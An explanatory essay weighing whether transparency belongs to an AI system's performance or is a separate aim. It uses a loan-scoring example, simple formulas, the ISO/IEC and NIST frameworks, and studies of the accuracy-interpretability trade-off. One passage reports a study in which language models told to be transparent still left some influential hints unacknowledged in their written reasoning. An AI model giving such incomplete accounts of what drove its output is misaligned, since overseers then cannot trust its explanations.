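# Should transparency count as part of an AI system's performance or as a separate objective?

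## What do transparency and performance mean for a deployed AI system?

An AI system's transparency is the degree to which the people concerned can understand what it does, why it gave a particular output and how far to rely on it. Its performance usually means how often its outputs are correct. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have argued for about a decade over how the two relate.

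Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications. The lender has trained the model on past borrowers' incomes, debts and late payments, and on whether each borrower repaid. The model gives each new applicant a score, and a score above a cut-off counts as a recommendation to lend. A loan officer sees the recommendation and makes the final decision by accepting or overruling it.

### Accuracy and outcome quality

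*Accuracy* is the share of the model's own outputs that are correct, measured without the people who use it. The lender can measure it before any officer uses the system, by running the model on past loans kept out of the training data and comparing its recommendations with whether the borrowers repaid. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that most standard measures need only the predictions and the true answers. *Outcome quality* is how good the final decisions are, after the officer has accepted, rejected or corrected the model's recommendations.

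A little algebra shows how the two come apart. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of correct recommendations that the officer accepts, and *c* the share of wrong ones that she overrules. Since she can only lend or refuse, overruling a wrong recommendation gives a right decision, and the share of right decisions is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

An officer who accepts everything has *r* = 1 and *c* = 0, and her decisions are exactly as good as the model. If she throws out good recommendations and misses the bad ones, the lender ends up with worse decisions than the model would have made alone. If she catches errors and leaves the rest in place, it ends up with better ones. (A real lender would also weigh the errors, because a default usually costs more than a good customer turned away.)

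*Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means following it when it is wrong. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that in most high-risk uses a person decides how to act on the model's output, so its accuracy carries over to the final decisions only if that person relies on the model appropriately.

### Interpretable and opaque models

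An *interpretable model* is one whose workings a person can follow, such as a short decision tree or a points-based score. Credit scoring has long used models of roughly this sort. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Lipton notes that the company gives interpretability as a reason for this choice. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) says a simple model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

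An *opaque model* is one whose computations are too many or too abstract for a person to follow, even though anyone with access can inspect them. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a widely used image-recognition network, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs some 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. Printing them all out would give a complete explanation, but no one could use it. The operations are also hard to interpret individually because, in Buijsman's account, a single one corresponds to nothing with a name, like income or debt. The usual nickname, "black box", is therefore slightly off, since people can look inside the model but can't understand what they find.

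The word "interpretable" covers several ideas, and Lipton's paper is the standard reference for distinguishing them. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input and weight has a plain meaning, even if the whole model is too large to hold in mind. It is algorithmically transparent if the training procedure is understood well enough to prove that it settles on a single solution. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, a linear model with thousands of inputs has the mathematical guarantee but is too large to work through by hand, and a deep enough decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Readable weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also has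 data on old age and weak immunity. Calling a model interpretable therefore conveys little without specifying the sense.

### Five ways to explain one refusal

An *explanation* is information offered as the reason for a particular output or for a system's general behaviour. For example, a lender's officer might want to know why an applicant's score fell below the cut-off. Explanations differ in their *faithfulness*, which is how accurately they describe what produced the output.

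If the model is a points score, the model itself is the explanation. For example, an applicant might get 40 points for income and 25 for two years without a late payment, and lose 15 for heavy debts. The total is 50, below the pass mark of 60, so the application is refused. The officer can check the sum, and the explanation is faithful because the sum produced the refusal.

If the model is opaque, the lender needs a *post hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after training. The most common kind ranks the features that mattered most, for example debt ratio first, then recent late payments, then a short time in the current job. LIME, a method that Gilpin and colleagues describe, gets such a list by feeding the model many slightly altered versions of the application, recording how the output changes, and fitting a weighted sum to the results. The weighted sum approximates the model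 for applications similar to this one. Researchers can measure how closely it matches the model's output, and the match may be poor.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed a decision, for example "approved if income were 3,000 higher". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for automated decisions. The explanation gives the values that led to the score and other values that would have led to a different score with everything else unchanged. Ideally, it gives the smallest such change. It describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without describing the model's internals. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once (more income, less debt, or some of each), and the applicant may be unable to make the smallest change, so the paper suggests offering several varied counterfactuals.

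Some systems now include a language model, which can write out its reasoning. It might explain, for example, that it recommends refusing an applicant because her debts are high for her income, even though she has a steady job. This kind of explanation is easy to read, but its faithfulness is the hardest to judge by eye, because a fluent paragraph can omit something that influenced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) measured how often language models acknowledged hints in the material they received. In one of its experiments, models explicitly told to be transparent still acknowledged only 85 to 90 percent of the hints, depending on the type of hint.

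Last, the screen might show only a confidence score, such as "refuse, 93 percent". Gunning and Aha use a bare number like this to illustrate what was wrong with existing systems in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 article on a programme run by the US military's research agency. Their imaginary classifier reports a cat with probability 0.93, whereas the improved version would mention fur, whiskers and claws. A confidence score gives no reason for the output, but it helps a person judge how far to rely on it if the score is well calibrated, meaning that about 93 of every hundred refusals at 93 percent turn out to be right. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, accordingly counts confidence and uncertainty among what a person overseeing an AI system needs to see.

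### Who needs to understand what

None of the five is best for everyone. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a large survey of the field, defines explainability relative to an audience, so the details or reasons that make a model's functioning clear to one group may not help another.

The developer wants to find faults before customers do. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. With an opaque model, developers generally discover such a mistake by testing, because nobody can find it in advance by inspecting the network.

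The loan officer, as the system's user, needs to know when to accept a score and when to doubt it. Gunning and Aha describe the aim as a user who knows when the system will succeed, when it will fail and why it erred. How much explanation a user can absorb depends on the time available. The National Academies distinguish a live display of what a system is doing from explanations of its reasoning, which generally come afterwards. They expect people in fast military operations to decide from the display and use explanations mainly to understand the system better next time. A loan officer usually has time to read both.

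According to Wachter and colleagues, an explanation can help the applicant understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a different result. They argue that none of the three requires an account of the model's internal logic.

An auditor reviews thousands of applications together to check whether the lender is treating people lawfully. High accuracy doesn't show that it is, as Lipton observes about racial discrimination, and explanations of single decisions may not show it either. Buijsman reports an argument by the philosopher Maya Krishnan that the distribution of outcomes across groups is enough to detect bias, so the model doesn't need to be interpretable for this purpose.

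These interests can conflict. An applicant who knows that her debt ratio counts can improve the ratio, and so her credit score, by getting a higher credit limit and keeping her spending the same, even though she is no more able to repay. Lipton uses this example to show how people can game a credit score, and that risk gives companies one reason to keep the details of their models secret.

"Transparency" can also mean a company's disclosures about itself, which causes confusion. The National Academies mention organisational, process and data transparency alongside the algorithmic and decision kinds. A lender could publish who built its model, where the data came from and how many complaints it received, and the officer would still not know why this applicant scored 50. Such disclosures matter for other reasons, but the dispute about performance concerns people's understanding of the system.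 Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, use a narrower definition, in which algorithmic transparency is the openness of an algorithm's inner workings to human scrutiny. They prefer what they call justifiability, an understanding of why the decision is correct. The two can differ because a good reason for refusing a loan may not be what led the system to refuse it.

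### The trade-off claim

People who treat transparency as a separate objective often say that increasing it reduces performance. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) states this *trade-off claim* most carefully. It says that for some real-world tasks, "increasing the performance of the model necessarily decreases the explainability of the model", and vice versa.

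The word "some" makes the claim modest, so one interpretable model that does as well as its opaque rivals on one task does not refute it. But "necessarily" makes the claim strong, because a ranking with opaque models at the top shows only that nobody has yet built an interpretable model as good. Crook and colleagues prefer "performance" to "accuracy" because researchers also score models by other measures, but the measures they name all concern the model alone and leave out the loan officer.

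The idea that interpretability and accuracy conflict goes back at least to the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), who compared single decision trees with random forests, which grow many trees on varied versions of the same data and combine their votes. On a letter-recognition test, the single tree misclassified 12.4 percent of letters and the forest 3.4 percent. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma and advised pursuing accuracy first, then trying to understand the model.

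In the same paper, Breiman noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, an idea that critics of the trade-off now use against it. The *Rashomon set* is the collection of all models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. It is named after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories of one event. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it is likely to contain a simple model.

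For most of the following two decades, though, events seemed to support Breiman. Neural networks that were far larger and harder to interpret than his forests came to dominate image recognition, speech and translation. DARPA made the trade-off part of its plans for the programme that Gunning and Aha describe. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), dates the programme's design to 2015 and its research to the years from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha wrote of an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability and drew a graph with neural networks at one end and decision trees at the other. They called the graph notional, meaning that it illustrated the idea without plotting measurements. The agency's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "performance-versus-explainability trade space" from which developers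 could choose. By the end of 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues were stating the trade-off as fact in their introduction.

Some people hold that a system performs well if its outputs are right often enough, and that transparency is a separate aim to be weighed against any accuracy lost in pursuing it. Others hold that a system performs worse if people cannot understand it, however accurate it is, because they have to rely on, question and correct its outputs.

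## In what ways could transparency be part of performance?

The claim that transparency is part of performance can mean three things, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others. It can be a definition of performance that includes transparency along with qualities such as accuracy. It can be a causal claim that people make better final decisions with a system they understand. Or it can set a minimum, so that a system below some level of transparency has not done its job, however accurate it is. The rival view treats transparency as a separate objective with a value of its own. People who hold this view may care a great deal about transparency, and may even give up some accuracy to get it, but they count the lost accuracy as lost performance.

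Each version has a simple formula, and the loan example shows how they differ. Suppose the lender can choose between two models:

| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (*a*) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Share of the model's errors that officers catch (*c*) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Share of correct outputs that officers wrongly overrule (*o*) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Transparency score from 0 to 1 (*T*) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

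All of these inputs are invented. The catch rates matter most, and they are based on the assumption that officers spot more mistakes when they can follow a model's workings, which researchers dispute. The example can therefore show how the versions work, but it isn't evidence for any of them.

### Transparency as one quality on a list

If performance is a list of qualities, the lender can combine them in a weighted sum:

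(1 − *w*) × *A* + *w* × *T*

Here *A* is the model's accuracy (*a* in the table), *T* is its transparency score, and *w* is the weight given to transparency, between 0 and 1. With *w* = 0, performance is just accuracy. With *w* = 0.10, the opaque model scores 0.830 and the interpretable model 0.863. The interpretable model scores higher when *w* is above about 0.05.

That easy win depends on the transparency scores. If the same two models had scored 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, *w* would have to exceed about 0.23. The definition doesn't determine which scores are right, and measuring *T* is itself hard.

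A weighted sum also lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Suppose a third model has an accuracy of 0.82 and a perfect transparency score. With *w* = 0.10 it scores 0.838 and beats the opaque model, although it misjudges 180 of every 1,000 applications and the opaque model misjudges 100. Anyone who uses this formula has to decide how much transparency is worth, how to score it, and whether it should be able to compensate for wrong answers.

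The international standard ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is the closest thing to an official list of the qualities of a good AI system. The committee started from an existing list for ordinary software with eight headings, such as security, reliability and usability. Natale (2022), in *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how it kept all eight and added new entries under four of them. The committee placed transparency under usability, while functional correctness, which means giving correct results with the needed precision, falls under functional suitability. It therefore treated transparency as part of a system's quality but separate from its correctness.

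ISO/IEC defines transparency by how far appropriate information about a system reaches the people concerned. This information can include training data, test results and logs. This is a weaker requirement than understanding, since a lender could give its officers a thick manual and they might still not understand the system.

The standard also lists transparency under users' satisfaction, in a second set of qualities for systems in use, and again among the things that reduce risks to society. These are different reasons for wanting transparency, so an officer who needs to operate the system, a customer who wants to be satisfied with it and a citizen who wants protection from it could each ask for transparency and mean different information.

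The standard gives the definition less support than it first seems to. It supports the claim that transparency is part of *quality*, but its drafters avoid using "performance" for how well a model gets things right. They prefer "functional correctness" as the more specific term, and explain the choice in an annex. The list has a heading called "performance efficiency", but arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary from a software-architecture project, defines it as performance relative to the resources used. A loan model that produced scores quickly on cheap hardware would do well under that heading even if no one understood the scores.

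A revised edition does not seem to be out yet. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European version of the draft, keeps transparency under the same heading but renames that heading from "usability" to "interaction capability". It also specifies that performance efficiency covers response time, use of resources, capacity and environmental sustainability, which is a new entry. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026. ISO lists the text as under development, and CEN gives July 2027 as its publication date.

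The new heading is about how well users can operate a system to reach their goals. This suggests that the committee wants transparency at least partly for what it helps people do, which is closer to a causal claim than to a definition.

### Transparency as a cause of better decisions

On the causal version, what counts is the share of final decisions that are right:

*F* = *a* × (1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

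This is the earlier formula for outcome quality, with *o* in place of 1 − *r*. It doesn't include *T*, so transparency matters only if it changes one of the other numbers, for example by helping officers catch more errors.

Of 1,000 applications, the opaque model would get 900 right. The officers would wrongly overrule 18 of those but catch 20 of the model's 100 errors, so 902 final decisions would be right and *F* would be 0.902. The interpretable model would get only 870 right, and about 853 of those would survive the officers' review. But the officers would catch 65 of its 130 errors, bringing the total to about 918 and *F* to 0.918. The final decisions would therefore be more accurate with the interpretable model, even though it is less accurate on its own.

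The margin is easy to lose, though. The interpretable model performs better only if officers catch more than about 38 percent of its errors, nearly double the 20 percent they catch with the opaque model. Raising the catch rate to 30 percent would improve oversight, but the lender would still do better with the opaque model. The advantage would also disappear if reading the model's reasons led officers to overrule 4 percent of its correct outputs rather than 2 percent. An opaque model with an accuracy of 0.92 would match the interpretable model even if officers behaved the same way.

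By the same formula, officers improve on the model alone only if they catch more errors than they wrongly overrule correct outputs, that is, if (1 − *a*) × *c* is larger than *a* × *o*. With the opaque model, they add only two correct decisions per thousand. As models become more accurate, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly overrule. If a model is right 99 percent of the time, an officer who catches every error still lowers overall accuracy if she overrules more than about 1 percent of its correct outputs. So the case for transparency as a way to catch errors gets weaker as accuracy rises, at least when all errors matter equally.

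Errors often differ in importance, and the formula leaves that to judgement. The value of catching the 65 errors depends on how many were bad loans avoided and how many were good customers kept. *F* also leaves out the officers' time. If each explanation takes ten minutes to read, the lender might prefer that officers spend that time on something else.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, tend to think in terms of *F*. They treat the person and the machine as one team and measure the team's work. The National Academies' report on human-AI teaming takes the same approach, and Buijsman's argument about appropriate reliance is consistent with it.

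Unlike the definition, the causal version could be false for a given system. An explanation might persuade officers to accept errors they would otherwise have questioned. Then *c* would fall, and the explanation would have made the system worse as judged by *F*. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations raise *c* in practice.

### Transparency as a minimum

The third version sets a minimum level of transparency, *t*, and asks for the most accurate model that meets it:

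maximise *A* subject to *T* ≥ *t*

If the lender sets *t* at 0.5, only the interpretable model qualifies. At 0.1, both models qualify, and the opaque one is better because it is more accurate. At 0.9, neither qualifies, and the officers have to keep deciding without a model.

The lender's choice of model is the same for any minimum between 0.2 and 0.8, but it changes if the minimum moves from just above 0.2 to just below it. A model that falls short of the minimum is ruled out however accurate it is, and a model that meets it gets no credit for extra transparency. At *t* = 0.5, the lender would have to choose the interpretable model even if that model's accuracy were 0.60, unless the lender also set a minimum for accuracy.

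Software engineers already work with minimums like this. In requirements engineering, a functional requirement is a task the system must perform, such as scoring a loan application. A non-functional requirement is a standard or limit the system must meet while performing it, such as answering within two seconds. Requirements engineers often class explainability as a non-functional requirement, and ISO/IEC reports that people have treated trustworthiness in general as one.

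Non-functional requirements can be mandatory. A customer can reject a program that takes ten minutes to give the right answer. In the same way, the lender could require that officers correctly name the main reason for a refusal in nine out of ten test cases, and reject any model that fell short. Without such a pass mark, explainability is just one of the listed qualities, and the engineers still have to decide how much of it they want.

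Requiring a minimum level of transparency doesn't by itself show that transparency is part of performance, because that depends on the reason for the requirement. If officers need to know the main reason for a score to make the decisions they are responsible for, a system that hides that reason has failed at its job. But a legislature could impose the same minimum because it thinks applicants are owed an explanation, whether or not any decision gets better. Transparency would then be a separate objective, even though the formula is the same.

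The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines several of these ideas. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven groups of characteristics that make a system trustworthy. Accuracy comes under "valid and reliable", while "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" are two other groups. NIST uses "transparency" narrowly, for the information available about a system and its outputs. The chapter describes both accurate but opaque systems and transparent but inaccurate ones as undesirable.

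NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Taken literally, this rules out a weighted sum, because strength in one characteristic could not make up for weakness in another. Rating each system by its lowest score gives the opaque loan model 0.2 and the interpretable one 0.8. This method needs no weights, but the comparison makes sense only if 0.2 for transparency and 0.90 for accuracy are on the same scale, which someone has to decide.

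But elsewhere in the chapter, NIST asks organisations to balance the characteristics, which sounds more like weighing them against each other. It treats only validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, which suggests a minimum for accuracy rather than for transparency. If the lender required an accuracy of at least 0.88 and chose the most transparent model that met this minimum, it would choose the opaque one. NIST also wants measures of accuracy to take human-AI teaming into account, which is the concern behind *F*.

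The framework can't settle which version is right, and NIST doesn't claim that it does. It leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. NIST says an analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not what to do about it. The answer may be not to use AI, since NIST notes in *Manage*, part of the guidance that accompanies the framework, that an AI system is not always the right solution to a problem. NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which affects the treatment of transparency.

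### Transparency as a separate aim

People who hold the rival view score accuracy and transparency separately. The opaque model scores 0.90 for accuracy and 0.2 for transparency, and the interpretable model scores 0.87 and 0.8. Neither model is better on both, so someone has to decide whether the extra transparency is worth losing three points of accuracy.

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues that a trade-off between two measurements of a model doesn't necessarily mean that the values behind them conflict. Fazelpour gives two examples from medicine of writers who assume that it does, though they disagree about what to give up. Babic and colleagues would put accuracy first in diagnosis, but might accept a less accurate model for allocating scarce resources, as "the price we pay for procedural fairness". London holds that accuracy and reliability matter more than explanation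 in medical care, and doubts that sacrificing accuracy for interpretability is justified.

Fazelpour accepts that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy can exist. Let *H* be all the models the lender could train, and let *H_C* be those that meet some interpretability requirement. Since every model in *H_C* is also in *H*, the best model in *H_C* can be as accurate as the best model in *H*, but no more accurate. Let *H_A* be the Rashomon set, which contains the models in *H* whose accuracy is within ε of the best. The requirement lowers accuracy by more than ε only if *H_A* and *H_C* have no model in common.

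Whether interpretability conflicts with performance depends partly on how much extra error the lender accepts. The opaque loan model has an error rate of 0.10 and the interpretable one 0.13. If these are the best model available and the best interpretable one, the lender has to choose between interpretability and acceptable performance when it allows 0.02 of extra error, but not when it allows 0.04. Some demands for explanation don't restrict the choice of model, because many post hoc methods work with any model. These demands create no such trade-off, though the explanations may be unreliable.

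Even if there is a trade-off in this sense, the measurements may be poor stand-ins for what people value. Fazelpour's example is a healthcare model that used spending on patients as a measure of how much care they needed. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model could predict spending accurately and still get need wrong. Interpretability can likewise be a poor stand-in for trust. In one study that Fazelpour cites, people lost trust in a model's predictions after learning that they came from a simple decision tree. A lender that chose a simple tree to win its officers' trust might lose both accuracy and trust.

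A model is also usually only part of what produces a decision. Fazelpour draws on research showing that a group's results don't depend strongly on how good its individual members are. The best group may even leave out the best individual, because people who make the same mistakes can't correct each other. If the opaque model tends to fail on the same applications that confuse the officers, they will miss many of its errors, and a less accurate model with different weaknesses could be more useful to them. Some designers have given up some accuracy so that users could better understand when the system would go wrong.

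The effects can also change over time. Suppose officers have learned that the model is reliable for self-employed applicants. An update then makes it more accurate overall on the test data but less accurate for this group. If the officers go on accepting its scores, the lender's decisions may get worse. Fazelpour therefore thinks it can be worth giving up some accuracy to keep an updated model consistent with what its users have learned about it.

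Fazelpour replies to London that even someone who cares most about accurate medical decisions may have reason to choose a less accurate model if doctors make better decisions with it. Similarly, the lender in the loan example gives up three points of model accuracy and gains about one and a half points in *F*.

I think this objection succeeds against the inference, but it leaves the practical question open.

 

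The reply shows that a less accurate model *can* lead to better decisions, but it does not show that interpretable models usually lead to better decisions. Fazelpour notes that some post hoc explanations have made experts less watchful, which would lower *c*. The argument about teams also does not apply when a system acts alone. If no officer reviews the scores, *c* and *o* are both zero, *F* equals *a*, and the lender loses three points by choosing the interpretable model.

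Conflicts between values also remain. Fazelpour points out that organisations sometimes leave a term like "good applicant" vague on purpose, so that people who disagree about its meaning can still agree on a procedure and use their discretion in individual cases. A model needs a precise definition, and choosing one can reopen the disagreement. Comparing accuracy scores would not reveal this drawback of greater clarity.

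### Is the definition more than a choice of words?

Two managers at the lender could disagree only about whether the word "performance" covers transparency, and they would still rank every pair of models in the same order. The first manager counts transparency as part of performance, with a weight of 0.10 against 0.90 for accuracy. The second defines performance as accuracy alone and treats transparency as a separate good, with each point of it worth a ninth of a point of accuracy. Their rankings match because the second manager's total is always the first's divided by 0.9.

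How performance is defined can still have practical effects. A contract that required only "performance of at least 0.88", with performance meaning accuracy, would admit the opaque model and exclude the interpretable one, and perhaps nobody would think to ask whether the officers could understand either. A list helps to prevent this, and ISO/IEC intends its list partly as a check on whether a set of requirements is complete. If performance means accuracy, a person who asks for transparency also seems to be asking for a concession. Putting transparency on the list may instead require anyone who wants to leave it out to say why.

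On the other hand, a combined score hides information. A buyer who sees only a performance score of 0.84 can't tell whether the model is very accurate but hard to understand, or easy to understand but often wrong. She could tell from two separate scores. The lender can get most of the benefit of the definition by listing both qualities as requirements without combining them into one score.

Performance could include any number of things, so the definition also needs a reason to include transparency. One possible reason is that officers make better decisions with a system they understand, which is the causal version. Another is that they can't do their job without understanding it, which is the minimum. If the reason is instead that applicants deserve to know why the lender refused them, people who treat transparency as a separate objective already accept it. So the definition is mostly a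 choice of words, and the argument for it has to come from one of the other views.

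## Does an understandable model have to be less accurate?

The three points of accuracy that the lender in the loan example gave up for an interpretable model were invented, and on real credit data the gap can vanish. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model on credit histories that FICO had released for a competition, with 23 facts about each borrower. Two of the models were opaque: boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, predicted 72.3 percent of cases correctly, and an eight-layer neural network 72.2 percent. Plain logistic regression reached 73.1 percent. The best result, 73.8 percent, came from an interpretable model that scores groups of related facts separately and then combines the scores. Each figure is uncertain by about two points, so the exact ranking means little, but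 the opaque models showed no lead.

FICO and its partners had set up the competition to find post hoc explanations for opaque models, because they thought no interpretable model would be accurate enough. But a single decision tree with seven end points was also about 72 percent accurate, and an algorithm found it in 8.1 seconds.

Rudin argues that the same result should occur wherever chance plays a large part in the outcome, and that it isn't a fluke of this one dataset.

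### From noisy outcomes to simple models

Suppose two borrowers have identical files. One repays, and the other loses her job and defaults. Rudin calls a problem like this noisy, because the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. If seven in ten borrowers with a given file repay, no model that uses only the file can be right about more than 70 percent of them on average, however complex it is.

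Rudin and colleagues describe how noise can lead to simple models, starting with the fact that noise makes a model's accuracy harder to measure. If each prediction counts as right or wrong, the variance per case is *a* × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy. That is about 0.20 for a model with 72 percent accuracy and 0.01 for one with 99 percent accuracy. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for the first model and 0.3 for the second.

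A flexible model can then fit the accidents in its training data, such as a run of defaults among borrowers who happened to share a postcode. It looks good on past loans and does worse on new ones. The developer notices this when she tests the model on held-out data, and she switches to a simpler class of models to stop it. She has to do so even if the real causes of default are complicated, because she can't tell the complicated pattern from the accidents. (More data weakens this step. A lender with ten million past loans can afford a more complex model than a lender with five thousand.)

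A larger fraction of the models in the simpler class performs nearly as well as the best one. Rudin and colleagues call this fraction the Rashomon ratio. They take a large ratio as a sign that many different models would do about equally well, some of them probably even simpler.

The last step needs a proof, which rests on two assumptions. Let *F* be a class of complex models and *S* a subclass of simple ones. Let the distance between two models measure how much they differ as functions, and let *R* be the Rashomon set in *F*.

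- *R* is large. It has room for *k* balls of radius *δ*, where a ball contains every model within distance *δ* of its centre. The centres are at least 2*δ* apart, so the balls don't overlap.
- *S* approximates *F* well. For every model in *F*, there is a simple model within distance *δ*.

We assumed that every model has a simple model within *δ* of it, so there is one within *δ* of each ball's centre. That simple model is inside the ball and therefore inside *R*. Since this holds for every ball, *R* contains at least *k* simple models, and fitting more balls into the Rashomon set raises this minimum.

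Rudin and colleagues think the approximation assumption is reasonable for tables of data, such as one with a row for each borrower and a column for each fact. Any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree, and a shallow tree can often approximate a deep one. The argument doesn't identify which simple model is accurate, though, and accurate models can rely on different facts. On the FICO data, the boosted trees relied most on an outside risk estimate, logistic regression on how much of their available credit borrowers were using, and the best-scoring model on the number of recent credit inquiries. A lender could therefore give a refused applicant a different reason depending on which of the three models it used, even though their accuracy is similar.

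The answer also depends on which models count as simple. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because he compared opaque models with linear models and with trees from CART, his 1984 algorithm. A linear model has to raise or lower the predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age. The risk that someone will reoffend falls with age and then levels off, so a straight line fits it badly. A *generalised additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values, and a person can still read each curve. CART builds a tree one split at a time without looking for the best tree overall. Computers can now search for the best small tree directly, which wasn't practical in 1984.

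### Fixed labels

The argument has less force when chance plays no part in the answer. Rudin gives the example of a picture of a chair, which will always contain a chair, so the input determines the label. She contrasts such problems with noisy ones, like predicting whether a borrower will default or a person will reoffend, and she says that neural networks dominate image recognition and language because those problems aren't noisy. Breiman's letter-recognition test wasn't noisy either.

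Fixed labels don't always produce a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the classes are far apart. A trade-off is more likely when the labels follow a complicated rule with no noise, because only a few models will come close to the best one, and those few may not include a simple model.

An opaque model's outputs have no random variation, since the same application always gets the same score. Rudin and colleagues point out that a simple model built to imitate an opaque one will therefore usually lose some precision, even if a simple model trained on the real repayments would have been just as accurate as the opaque one. This is one reason Rudin objects to post hoc explanations.

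### Interpretable and opaque models on tables of data

Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared simple and opaque models on nearly 100 benchmark classification datasets, covering tasks such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, published in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that a simple model could be used on almost 70 percent of the datasets without losing accuracy. Simple models were less accurate on the other 30 percent or so, but these percentages don't show by how much.

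An older result has the same limitation. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that simple models often reach more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. The remaining few percent could matter a great deal in diagnosing cancer, even if they might not in recommending films.

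*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) gives scores for individual datasets, so readers can see the size of the loss in accuracy. It compares logistic regression and ordinary decision trees with several opaque models on seven datasets. It also tests XNNTab, a neural network that the researchers designed to be interpretable. The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds the members of every class with few false alarms.

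| Task | Better of the two simple models | Boosted trees | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Income level | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.948 |
| Car evaluation | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.955 |
| Type of forest cover | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.634 |

This is roughly the pattern Rudin's theory predicts. The better simple model is within three points of boosted trees on credit risk, departing customers and income, where chance and missing information matter a lot. It is ten points behind on forest cover and nineteen behind on gestures. Seven datasets can't establish a rule, but they show why an average over many datasets can mislead someone working with only one.

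The gesture data also shows a practical problem with the theory. Boosted trees score lower on gestures than on credit risk, so a developer who took a low score as a sign of noise would conclude that a simple model was good enough, and she would be badly wrong. A low score can mean that the outcome is random, or that it follows a pattern the model has only partly captured. Rudin and colleagues think people can usually tell from the type of data how noisy it is, but they more cautiously recommend training opaque models first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with a modern interpretable method.

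Some of the gaps in the table may come from testing weak simple models, which is why the word "modern" matters. Elhadri and colleagues didn't include a generalised additive model or an optimised tree among their simple models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter, using tests of 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. The task was to predict a number, such as a price, in 137 of the datasets and to choose between two classes in the other 79. Explainable boosting machines, a kind of generalised additive model, were best at predicting numbers, and ordinary linear models were near the bottom. Explainable boosting machines were also slightly ahead in the two-class tasks, but most of the other methods were too close to rank, and nothing Billa and colleagues measured about a dataset reliably predicted which method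 would do best.

Billa and colleagues included no opaque models, so their results can't show whether interpretable models are less accurate. They do show that making a model interpretable can take more computing time. An algorithm that searches for the best small tree took roughly 100 times as long as one that builds an ordinary tree, though its trees were much smaller and nearly as accurate. Billa and colleagues call the extra time an "interpretability tax", but they capped each final training run at five minutes on a single processor core, so the extra time would be trivial for a lender that retrains its model a few times a year.

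Two other comparisons point in the same direction, though with less detail. Billa and colleagues say that a study by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on generalised additive models, provides strong evidence against the trade-off. Crook and colleagues write that the reality is more complicated than the usual picture of a trade-off, citing *It's Just Not That Simple*, a study of public-policy data by Bell and colleagues (2022).

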